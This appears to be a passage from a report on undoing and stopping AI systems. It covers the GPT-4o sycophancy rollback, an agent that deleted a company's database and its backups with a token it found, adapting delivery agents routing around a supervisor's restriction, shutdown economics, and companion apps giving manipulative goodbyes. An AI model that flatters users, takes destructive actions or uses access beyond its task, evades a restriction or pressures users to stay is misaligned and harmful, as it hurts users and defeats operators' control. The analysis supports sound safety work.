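In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model praised users too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to raise) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

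OpenAI had checked the update before launch. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of those that decided the launch measured flattery. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their behaviour with that of the others, users liked it. They were also more likely to return every day, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, learned from four employees for their *New York Times* investigation. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, and then events moved quickly:

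- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began giving users the update, and by Friday everyone had it.
- Over the weekend, users complained of absurd flattery. One asked in mockery whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT saw potential in it. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving acceptably.
- Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery.
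- On Monday 28 April, it began the full rollback, which took around 24 hours.
- On Tuesday 29 April, free users had the earlier version back, and paying users were to follow later that day, as The Decoder (2025) reported.

Changing the system prompt was the faster remedy because the prompt is only text and the same model could keep running. A full rollback means loading the earlier weights onto the computers that serve users and moving traffic to them. OpenAI spread the rollback over a day to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

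The rollback could not undo the conversations of the preceding days or anything people had done because of them. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a rare bad decision would have happened many times.

Withdrawing the April update also restored a version that was sycophantic, though less so. OpenAI described the earlier model as more balanced, which was true by comparison. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version OpenAI had just restored. Going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. The less flattering GPT-5 did not become the default until August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations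 with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. Nobody can attribute those cases to the few days of the April update, which is a reason not to treat its withdrawal as the end of the problem.

Outside developers who built on GPT-4o could not go back to a version of their choice. Wu (2026) notes in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI never gave them fixed copies of the model's later versions. The newest fixed version they could choose dated from November 2024.

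### Trying an update on a few users first

Testing an update on a small share of users first limits the harm done before a rollback begins. Suppose an assistant holds 10 million conversations a day, and an update causes a harmful reply in 1 of every 10,000. A full release would cause 1,000 harmful conversations a day, or 4,000 if the developer takes four days to detect the fault. A trial on 1% of conversations would cause 40 in the same four days.

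The comparison slightly overstates the trial's benefit, because it assumes that detection takes equally long either way. If every harmful conversation led to a complaint and the developer noticed after 40 complaints, a full release would reach that number in about an hour, and the harm before detection would be the same in both cases. The trial would still help, because withdrawing a version takes time. A 24-hour rollback like OpenAI's would allow up to 1,000 more harmful conversations after a full release and up to 10 more after the trial.

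Small trials are bad at finding rare harms. If a system handles 10 million conversations a day, a fault that occurs in 1 of every 10 million would appear about once a day after a full release, but only about once in 100 days in a trial covering 1% of conversations. A four-day trial would have only a 4% chance of including a case, and a 95% chance would require about 300 days. Enlarging the trial to 10% of conversations would cut this to 30 days, but it would expose ten times as many people to every other fault.

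None of this would have helped OpenAI in April 2025, because the flattery was common and the trial users who encountered it liked it. A larger trial would have measured the same approval with a smaller margin of error. OpenAI has since concluded that it relied too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, which a trial of a few days was unlikely to reveal. It promised to test for sycophancy before launches, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B results look good, and to add an early test phase for volunteers.

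### Undo for agents

Rolling back a model does not restore the files and accounts that its agents have changed. Restoring them depends on the surrounding services. At PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car-rental businesses, an agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and its attached backups with a single command. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates the incident to 24 April 2026. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the outage lasted 30 hours.

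Railway, a cloud company, hosted the data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, later wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. It was working on an unrelated problem and treated deletion as a reasonable step. It found an access token on the user's computer that happened to give access to the whole account. Railway's dashboard gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the same command from a program took effect immediately. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway first indicated it could not recover the data, then restored it, apparently in full.

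**Delayed execution** was Railway's main remedy. Every deletion, including the deletion of backups, now waits 48 hours, whether a person or a program orders it. The delay suits deletion because people seldom need data erased immediately, but it is much less suitable for a share sale or an ambulance dispatch. It also helps only if someone checks during the 48 hours. Railway also lets users collect changes to their systems in a list and review them before any take effect. Zhai and colleagues similarly recommend that designers put irreversible steps as late in a task as possible. An agent organising a conference can then draft the programme, compare venues and write the invitations before it pays a deposit.

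**Checkpoints** are saved copies of an earlier state. Claude Code makes them, but Anthropic warns that they cover only the agent's direct edits to files, not changes it makes through system commands. An ordinary backup can restore files that checkpoints miss. William Baude, a law professor in Chicago, used Dropbox to recover a year of lecture notes that Claude had deleted while renumbering pages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

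Restoring a saved copy can destroy work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, had someone else edit it afterwards, and then tried to undo the agent's edit in three ways. Restoring the whole saved file erased the other person's work every time. A more cautious program restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit, so it left both edits in place. Merging the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the later one if the two were in separate paragraphs, but left the decision to a person if they were on the same line. In a database, after someone added a row to a table the agent had created, deleting the table made the database look exactly as it had at the start but erased the new row. An undo therefore has to remove the mistake and keep everything legitimate that people did afterwards.

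Other researchers have worked on returning the agent itself to a checkpoint. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the agent's context and its working environment together, because an agent that remembers undone edits will act on false beliefs. The agent also keeps information from its failed attempts. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), an agent can request a return to an earlier state when its approach is failing, and it keeps a lesson about what went wrong.

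Restoring an agent to an earlier state is also dangerous if it erases the agent's memory of what it has done. If an agent pays an invoice at 10:05 and its operator restores it to its state at 10:00, it may pay the invoice again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews several works that demonstrate this problem. The remedy is to keep a separate log of actions that have already reached the outside world, so that the restoration doesn't erase it, and to have the software check that log before it lets the agent act.

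**Compensating actions** come from database engineering, where Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga pattern in 1987. A saga divides a long job into steps and pairs each step with an action that offsets it. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't find a rental car, the program cancels the hotel and then the flight. *POLAR* (2026) traces how researchers have adapted sagas to language models. SagaLLM prepares the offsetting actions while planning, and STRATUS gives a separate undo agent a list of everything done so far. Both depend on outside parties accepting the offsetting actions, and a hotel may not allow cancellations.

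Zhai and colleagues prove that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with the user's wishes, no algorithm can avoid the loss involved in compensating for it. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions. In practice, companies can make agents easier to correct by adding a cancel command to their services, something a better model cannot supply. A good algorithm can still avoid needless losses. The one Zhai and colleagues propose finds the earliest step that conflicts with a changed request, undoes the work from that step onwards and keeps the earlier work. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, it did about as well as starting from scratch and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps.

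**Confirmation** means asking a person before the agent takes a step that cannot be undone. It works only if the person reads the question, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, but the high rate suggests that many people approve out of habit. In Anthropic's data from early 2026, new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 previous sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they seem to have moved from approving steps to watching the agent work. Watching is less effective than approval when a single command can do the harm, as happened at PocketOS.

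It would be better for agents to ask for approval rarely, and only for steps that matter. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would need to ask about four times a day, but software has to recognise those four actions. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recordings of agents under attack and checked which rules would have paused the harmful action. A rule requiring approval only for severe actions caught 9 of 29, while one requiring it for every change caught 18. Their own rule caught all 29 because it also treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak once the agent had read private data, which the agent can put in the address it requests. But their rule also produced 1,904 approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs, compared with 1,087 for the rule about severe actions.

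Few agents in use can undo much of what they have done. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously and keep a memory, calls rollback "the rarest capability" and finds that even fewer agents can undo outside effects, such as payments. If an attacker plants a false record in such an agent's memory and the agent acts on it, the operator usually cannot even list the resulting decisions.

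### Taking back an ability

Operators may also want to withdraw an ability that a system has acquired. This is harder when many agents work together and learn from one another. Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, call a multi-agent system reversible if an authorised supervisor can withdraw one of its abilities, keep it withdrawn while the agents adapt, and later restore useful cooperation under fresh authority. The agents may keep what they have learned, and harm already done may remain, so this is closer to the stopping half of Bergen's definition than to the undoing half.

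Han and Boyle give the example of a delivery company. Planning agents issue routes, checking agents verify them, dispatching agents send out the vehicles, and repair agents keep communications working. At first every trip needs a new route, so the supervisor can close a region by withholding its routes. Then the checking agents start saving verified routes for reuse, and the repair agents learn to restore failed communication links. Deliveries get faster, and no rules are broken. The next time the supervisor tries to close a region, vehicles keep entering it, because a checking agent sends a saved route over a repaired link to a dispatching agent. The supervisor can still withhold new routes, but deliveries no longer depend on them, a situation in which Han and Boyle call the restriction "operable but ineffective".

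To say when control has been lost, they set a risk ceiling, the highest acceptable probability of the forbidden effect, and a service floor, the least useful work that must continue. With the ceiling written as *ε* and the floor as *u*, an intervention *J* is acceptable if

Risk(*J*) ≤ *ε* and Service(*J*) ≥ *u*.

The risk is calculated for the worst way the agents might adapt. The system stays reversible as long as at least one authorised intervention meets both conditions at every stage of its growth. Suppose the conditions are at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that a vehicle enters the closed region and at least 90% of deliveries completed elsewhere. All the numbers in this example are invented.

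| Intervention | Chance of entry | Other deliveries | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding routes, before the agents learn | 1 in 2,000 | 95% | Yes |
| Withholding routes, after they learn | 1 in 3 | 95% | No |
| Gate on dispatch, after they learn | 1 in 1,500 | 92% | Yes |
| Shutting everything down | 0 | 0% | No |

The gate is a check at the point where vehicles leave that accepts a trip only if it has a current permit for its region. Agents may keep their saved routes, because they can no longer use them to move a vehicle without a permit. Han and Boyle want the supervisor to test the gate and put it into service before the old restriction fails, so that one of the two is always in force. The gate should be tested again after any new communication link or delegation of dispatch authority, because either could open a way around it.

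Han and Boyle propose a research agenda and have not yet tested it on working systems. They admit that the gate is easy to add once someone knows about the bypass, but that knowing about it in advance is hard. The worst-case risk also accounts only for the adaptations the supervisor thought of. Still, the delivery example shows a failure that ordinary monitoring would miss, since speed and compliance look perfect until someone tries to close a region. An operator can easily check for this failure by occasionally applying the restriction and seeing whether the vehicles stop.

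### Advice, secrets and published weights

Suppose a woman resigned on the Saturday after ChatGPT praised her business plan. When OpenAI restored the earlier model on Tuesday, that did not give her back her job, and only her employer could decide to rehire her. A car maker that finds faulty brakes can at least write to the owners, but an assistant's developer would first have to find out whose conversations had led to harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Such a search also means examining private conversations, which many users would reasonably resent.

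Disclosing a secret is permanent in a stricter sense, because deleting a message does not make its readers forget it. In Waghmare and Sufi's classification, no backup or special setting lowers the class of a disclosure. The owner can sometimes make the secret worthless, however. If a company's agent posts a password, the company can change it within minutes, and little harm remains if nobody used it in the meantime. A diagnosis or an unpublished invention cannot be replaced this way, so limits on an agent's permissions matter most for such information.

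Publishing a model's weights is also a disclosure, and it leaves the developer unable to correct faults discovered later in other people's copies. If GPT-4o had been an open-weight model in April 2025, OpenAI could have published a less flattering version, but everyone with a copy would have decided whether to install it. Some would never have heard of the fault, and others might have preferred the flattery. People with the weights can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and a later release would not restore them in the altered copies.

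The permanence of published weights also protects users, because nobody can take away a version they rely on in the way OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. A hospital that has tested one version thoroughly may value that protection more than the developer's ability to correct the model. But a developer that keeps its weights private can still publish them later, and it cannot recall them once it does.

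A cautious developer can therefore offer the model through its own service first, while the model can still be withdrawn, and publish the weights later. In the meantime, the developer will learn a good deal about ordinary use but little about what people do once they can retrain the model, unless it tries the most harmful kinds of retraining itself before publishing.

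## Dependence: why a working switch may go unused

A company that can stop its AI system within seconds may still leave it running, because a stop costs money and disrupts work. A rational operator stops the system only if the harm it expects to avert is greater than that cost. If *p* is the probability that the system will do harm unless someone stops it, *L* is the size of the loss and *C* is the cost of stopping, the operator should stop when

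*p* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose a travel insurer uses an AI agent to settle small claims (all figures are invented). One morning a clerk notices some odd payments. Her manager thinks there is a 5% chance that the agent has a fault that will lose the company £100,000 by the evening, so the expected loss from leaving it on is £5,000. In the agent's first months, a day without it costs £3,000 in overtime, so the manager should switch it off. Two years later, the company relies on the agent and a day without it costs £8,000. The manager should now leave it running, even though the off switch still works just as well.

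The manager needs to think the chance of a fault is above 3% to justify a stop at first, and above 8% later. Dependence makes operators wait for stronger evidence, and a fault can continue to do harm in the meantime. The rule is also uncomfortable to follow because, when the chance of a fault is 5%, nineteen out of twenty stops turn out to be unnecessary. A manager who is right to stop the system will therefore usually look overcautious the next day.

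The answer also depends on whose losses count. If customers bear four-fifths of the £100,000, the insurer's own expected loss is only £1,000, so it has no financial reason to make a stop that costs £3,000. A developer, by contrast, can be too quick to withdraw a model, since most of the disruption falls on its customers. Perez notes that S.B. 1047, a Californian bill vetoed in 2024, would have required a developer to consider whether shutting down its model could disrupt critical infrastructure.

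### How the cost of stopping grows

Economists have a name for processes in which earlier choices narrow later ones: path dependence. Bergen, who applies the idea to nuclear waste, takes it from the economists W. Brian Arthur and Paul David. In Arthur's account, such a process begins with a choice that could have gone another way. Increasing returns then set in, which means that each further use of the chosen technology makes the next one more attractive. Arthur identified four main kinds, and the insurer could experience all of them:

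- Scale economies: the insurer pays once to connect the agent to its records, so every additional claim is cheaper to process.
- Learning effects: the clerks find out how to instruct the agent and which of its decisions to check.
- Adaptive expectations: managers expect the agent to stay, so they plan next year's hiring around it.
- Network economies: airlines and hotels adapt their paperwork to such agents, which makes the agents more useful to every insurer.

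David looks at the small irreversibilities underneath, decisions that people can undo only at a real and sometimes substantial cost. None of them has to be dramatic. At the insurer, they might add up like this:

| Change at the insurer | Added cost of a day's stop | Total cost of a day's stop |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts work | – | £3,000 |
| The clerks' written rules go out of date, because only the agent's instructions receive updates | £500 | £3,500 |
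| Airlines send flight records in a format that only the agent reads | £1,000 | £4,500 |
| Two of the five clerks leave, and nobody replaces them | £2,000 | £6,500 |
| The other three get out of practice | £1,500 | £8,000 |

The total passes £5,000 when the two clerks leave. After that, a 5% suspicion no longer justifies stopping the system, though nobody at the company decided to disable the button or even discussed it.

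Such changes also make one another harder to reverse. Hiring two new clerks and changing the flight records back to a format they can read each help little without the other. The end state is lock-in, where past choices have made switching to an alternative very costly. Bergen notes that lock-in can last until something outside disrupts it.

He also counts non-physical commitments, such as regulations, habits of judging risk and the stories people tell about a technology. For example, if a hospital board has promised shorter waiting times because it has an AI system, switching the system off would mean publicly breaking that promise. Private users can also become emotionally attached to an assistant, which makes it harder for them to switch off.

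### What happens when people lose the AI

An organisation that switches off an AI system loses the system's help, and it loses more if its staff have become worse at the work since adopting it. Studies in medicine and education have found mixed evidence of this effect.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous, and some clinics use AI to mark possible growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. On the days without AI, they found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than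 they had before the system was introduced.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost it. The researchers counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that needs no laboratory test.

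| Doctors and measure | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced (polyps) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, less experienced (polyps) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss of skill after the AI was gone. They also found no lasting gain, since the less experienced doctors' higher rate in the last phase disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients. This trial is closer to a real shutdown than the Polish study because the doctors lost the AI altogether. But it can't rule out a moderate decline. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, and three of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

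There are several reasons to doubt that AI caused the Polish decline. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the four centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex but not for how busy the doctors were. The detection rate with the AI switched on was also only 25.3%, lower than the same doctors had achieved without AI a few months earlier. This difference may be chance, but a change in patients or workload would explain it more easily than lost skill would.

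Other specialists are similarly cautious. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that factors other than AI might have influenced the result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a separate study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's findings reassuring. So far, the evidence that experienced doctors lose their skill is weak.

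Dependence is stronger for people who let a chatbot do the whole task. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 participants. In the first, 354 people solved fraction problems online, and about half of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar that would give them the answers if they asked. After twelve problems, the researchers removed it without warning, and everyone attempted the same three final problems without AI. Those who had used the AI solved 57% of them, while those who had never had it solved 74%.

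That gap was probably inflated, because Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and the AI could help weak participants meet this cutoff. In the second experiment, with 667 people, they tested everyone before the AI appeared, and the gap was smaller, at 71% against 77%.

How people had used the AI seemed to matter more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, 61% of those with the AI said they had mainly asked it for answers, and this group later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. All the groups had started at a similar level, but participants chose how to use the AI, so this comparison doesn't prove that hints are safer.

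These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and participants earned nothing extra for correct answers. Some of the drop may therefore reflect temporary annoyance at losing a convenient tool. In the first experiment, people who had lost the AI also skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% in the other group. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes a longer trial by Bastani and colleagues that makes annoyance a less likely explanation. In autumn 2023, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that had safeguards to protect learning, and the rest with their textbooks and notes. Once the AI was gone, students who had used the ordinary chatbot got grades 17% lower than those who had practised without AI.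 The safeguards prevented most of this loss.

The colonoscopy system and the chatbots differ in how much of the work they take over, which may explain the different results. A doctor whose screen marks a suspicious spot still steers the camera and decides what the spot is. A student who types "answer?" does neither the calculation nor the checking. If this explanation is right, the difficulty of stopping will grow fastest where AI completes whole tasks, as agents do.

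### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

In 2026, the US Defense Department had to remove an AI assistant that many of its staff relied on. Anthropic had won a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and its assistant, Claude, became the first AI model approved for classified networks, according to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026). Early in 2026, the department asked Anthropic to lift some of its limits on military use. Anthropic refused because it feared the military might use Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 3 March, the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave itself and its contractors six months to stop using the company's products.

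Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimated that swapping one model for another on a classified network would take minutes, but that retraining the people who relied on the old model would take much longer. Contractors also had to get the changed systems recertified, which could take months. According to the title of Capacity's article, some users expected the whole replacement to take a year and a half.

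Many Pentagon staff didn't want to stop using Claude. In Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), an IT contractor said the department's career IT staff hated the decision because they had only just got operators comfortable with AI. The contractor considered Claude the best model and complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some users deliberately delayed switching. Others prepared to go back to Claude because they expected the Pentagon and Anthropic to settle. This illustrates Arthur's adaptive expectations, since few people will work to learn a replacement if they think the old tool will be back in a month.

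By mid-September, the department was close to moving all its classified AI work to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Two weeks later, a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting (Federal Times, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*), which gave users less reason to wait for a reversal. On 5 October, the BBC reported that the department had stopped using Claude, more than a month after its end-of-August target. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's report, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. One of them was the Maven Smart System, a data platform run by Palantir, where Claude sorted and analysed intelligence.

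The removal therefore took about seven months, longer than planned but less than half as long as some users had predicted. It helped that the department could give orders to its contractors as well as its staff, that it had set a deadline, and that OpenAI, Google and xAI were all willing to supply replacements. The replacements matter most for judging the case, because they meant that staff never had to work without an AI assistant. If a danger common to all such models had forced the department to switch them off together, it would have had no replacements and less than seven months to act.

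### When dependence is worth having

People depend on electricity, refrigeration and the internet, and few would stop relying on them just to make them easier to switch off. Someone could fairly ask why AI should be different.

For the insurer, this objection is convincing. Suppose the agent saves £2,000 every working day, or £500,000 a year, and there is one alarm a year. The insurer used to respond by stopping the agent at a cost of £3,000. Now it lets the agent run and accepts an expected loss of £5,000. Its dependence therefore costs it £2,000 a year, against savings of £500,000. Giving up those savings to keep the cost of stopping low would be a bad bargain. Part of *C* is in any case just the savings lost while the agent is off, at £2,000 per working day.

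The objection is weaker when those who gain from the dependence are not those who would be harmed. The insurer's savings do not help a customer whose money went to the wrong account. Liability may be as much a remedy here as engineering, because an insurer that has to compensate its customers in full will include their losses in its calculation.

It also fails to account for many organisations depending on the same model. If 10,000 companies each lose £8,000 during a day's stop, the total is £80 million. If the provider suspects a 5% chance that something is wrong, the potential loss would have to be at least £1.6 billion for the stop to be worthwhile overall. Each company may have made a sensible decision about its own work, but none had a reason to consider how it was adding to the cost of a general shutdown. Electricity creates the same problem, and society accepted that dependence and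 paid for backups, such as hospital generators, to keep the most important services running through a power cut.

### Making a stop cheaper

A fallback is a simpler system or a manual procedure that keeps a service going when the AI is off. Suppose the insurer keeps an older program that can settle the simplest claims, and this cuts the cost of a day's stop from £8,000 to £4,000. At a 5% suspicion, stopping now costs £1,000 less than the expected loss of £5,000 from leaving the AI on, so the manager can justify it. At 20%, the manager would have stopped anyway, and the fallback saves £4,000. A fallback is worth having if it costs less than it saves over the years, so a company that rarely has an alarm may reasonably decide against one.

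A service that runs on a large language model could fall back on a weaker model that people understand better. In February 2024, GPT-4 produced nonsense for several hours before OpenAI fixed the problem. A provider prepared for such a fault could immediately send its customers' requests to an earlier model, with the instructions reworded to suit it, and switch back after the repair. The provider would have to keep the earlier model running or ready to start, which ties up expensive chips, and customers would have to test their own work with it in advance. Perez notes that the AI Kill Switch Act, the bill before the US Congress, lists switching to a backup system or an earlier version among the measures the government would consider requiring.

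An earlier model can also share the fault. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering update in April 2025, the version it restored was also too flattering. A fallback model from another developer is less likely to have the same weakness, and a manual procedure is safer still, but the more a replacement differs from the original, the harder it is for staff to use.

A second supplier would have helped the many companies that lost access to Anthropic's two newest models in June 2026. Keeping one means paying for another contract, testing every important task on both models and training staff on both. It can also give less protection than expected, because two developers may rent computers from the same cloud company. A second assistant does not help an organisation that has to manage without any, as in the Pentagon's case.

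Organisations can find out what they depend on by deliberately switching the AI off for a while. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, urges organisations to plan for a shutdown because one could disrupt their daily work. An untested plan may miss something as simple as the unreadable flight records. A full day's rehearsal would cost the insurer £8,000. Sending one claim in ten to the clerks for a day would cost roughly £800 and still show whether they can do the work.

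Rehearsals may not be enough to keep people in practice, though. The Polish doctors worked without AI on many days, and their detection rate fell on those days. If the AI caused this, working regularly without it did not prevent the decline. The experiments with students and fractions suggest changing how people use the AI on ordinary days, for example by having it give trainees hints before answers. This slows the work, and employers who bought the AI for its speed may not accept that for everyone. They could limit the change to the staff who would have to take over in an emergency.

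Some services are too important to let each organisation decide for itself whether to prepare for losing its AI. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should have a legal duty to keep essential services going when their AI is interrupted. Performance could fall below normal, but a hospital would still have to be able to sort patients by urgency, a bank to authorise payments and a water company to maintain supply. Each sector would have separate rules because the effects of an interruption differ. American rules already require emergency and recovery plans in health care, electricity and banking, but Perez finds none that requires an organisation to be able to provide its service without AI. He also proposes that the supervising authority make its own continuity plan, so that it doesn't depend on the systems it may have to order stopped.

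This duty would be expensive, because a hospital would have to pay for staff, training and perhaps paper forms that it hardly ever uses, and patients would eventually bear the cost. But requiring only the minimum keeps the cost down, since sorting patients by hand for two days takes far fewer people than running the whole hospital without AI. It also directs the spending to the services whose disruption would be most dangerous, so an official who knows that emergency departments will keep working can order a shutdown on weaker evidence.

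All these remedies are easier to arrange before people rely on a system. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies methods from industries such as aviation to AI developers that use coding agents in their own work. One method is to identify a dangerous state and write a rule forbidding it. For dependence, the dangerous state is one in which an operator relies on a system too heavily to switch it off in time, and the rule is that deployment must not create dependencies that block a shutdown.

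Taken literally, the rule would forbid almost anything useful, because stopping a useful system always causes some loss. To make the rule workable, an operator can set a limit before launch on how much a stop may cost, then check each later change against it. With a limit of £5,000 a day, the insurer could have accepted the new format for flight records, but it could not have let two clerks go without first cutting the cost of a stop by £1,500 in some other way, perhaps by training people in another department to settle claims.

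Someone also has to enforce the ceiling when it becomes inconvenient. Carlucci and colleagues found that AI developers' published safety frameworks name a person or body that can expand a system's use inside the company, but none that can reduce it. The developers may have given someone that authority without publishing it. The insurer should probably not leave enforcement to the manager whose department saves £2,000 a day.

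## Leaving a conversation and losing an assistant

An individual can stop using an assistant by closing the app and not opening it again, with no staff to retrain or contracts to end. But the app's maker designs the process for leaving, and may earn more if the user stays. The maker can also change or remove an assistant that the user wanted to keep.

### What makes an assistant easy to leave

Someone who does not want the AI features that came with his web browser has to find the off control, which takes longer if every feature has its own setting in a different menu. The features then have to stay off after the next update, and the rest of the browser should work as before. If he is switching assistants, he also needs a copy of his saved chats and instructions that the new one can read. Wu cites an argument from earlier research on online platforms that a service can lock people in through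 the data they have already put into it. Being locked in also weakens their bargaining position when prices or quality change.

According to Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox*, version 148 of the browser has a single switch that blocks all its generative AI features, including any that Mozilla adds later. With the switch on, the user sees no pop-ups or reminders about AI, and the setting stays in place after updates. People who want only some of the features can control each one separately, from translation to the chatbot in the sidebar. Mozilla released this version on 24 February 2026, as reported in The Hacker News' *Disable Generative AI Features* (2026). Because the switch also blocks future features, the user doesn't have to object again at every release. It covers only what is built into the browser, so a chatbot on a shop's website will still appear.

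Leaving a service that someone has signed up for is often harder. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) lists some usual obstacles. Companies label the refusal button "No, I like paying full price", let people delete an account only from a desktop computer, or keep the data indefinitely. A chatbot makes another obstacle possible because it can reply when the user says goodbye.

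### How companion apps reply to a goodbye

Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.ai, offer chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. Many users say goodbye before they leave a chat. On Flourish, a companion app for wellbeing, 11.5% of 20,810 conversations contained a farewell, and people who had exchanged more messages were more likely to say one. An app can therefore often detect when someone is about to leave.

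To find out how apps respond when a user says goodbye, De Freitas and colleagues held 200 conversations on each of six popular apps, with GPT-4o writing the user's side. After four exchanges the simulated user said goodbye, and two people classified the app's reply. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none.

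The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 people. Each participant talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a farewell and received one of six replies. They could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Tactic | Reply in the experiment | Share of manipulative replies on the apps | Average time participants stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A friendly goodbye | – | 16 seconds |
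| Hinting at something to come | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 seconds |
| Pressing for an answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 seconds |
| Calling the exit premature | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds |
| Claiming to be hurt | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds |

The apps also sometimes ignored the farewell, which the experiment did not test. Some replies combined several tactics, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

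The hint kept participants in the conversation by making them curious, while the other tactics made them angry enough to write back. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. In a sample of participants who sent another message, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it. One offered to reconnect after 8 p.m., even though the chatbot had just pretended to grab them by the arm.

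An extra minute and a half matters little on one evening. It could add up for a lonely person who says goodbye every night, but the participants were strangers in a single paid session, and nobody has measured the effect over months. The results also don't carry over directly to general assistants such as ChatGPT, which De Freitas and colleagues deliberately left out. An audit of replies can't establish whether the companies designed them or the models picked them up from human drama and role-play. Flourish does show that a companion app can do without them.

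In a further experiment, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it to others, and needy or coercive wording had the largest effect. But the hint kept people longest, and only about 4% of those who replied to it reacted negatively. A company tracking usage and complaints would therefore have little commercial reason to remove it.

In most cases, the better design is for the assistant to say goodbye and add nothing. It should make an exception when the farewell itself suggests that the user may be in danger. Offering a crisis line to someone who writes "goodbye, everyone will be better off" also delays the exit, but for the user's benefit.

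### Rules on breaks and exits

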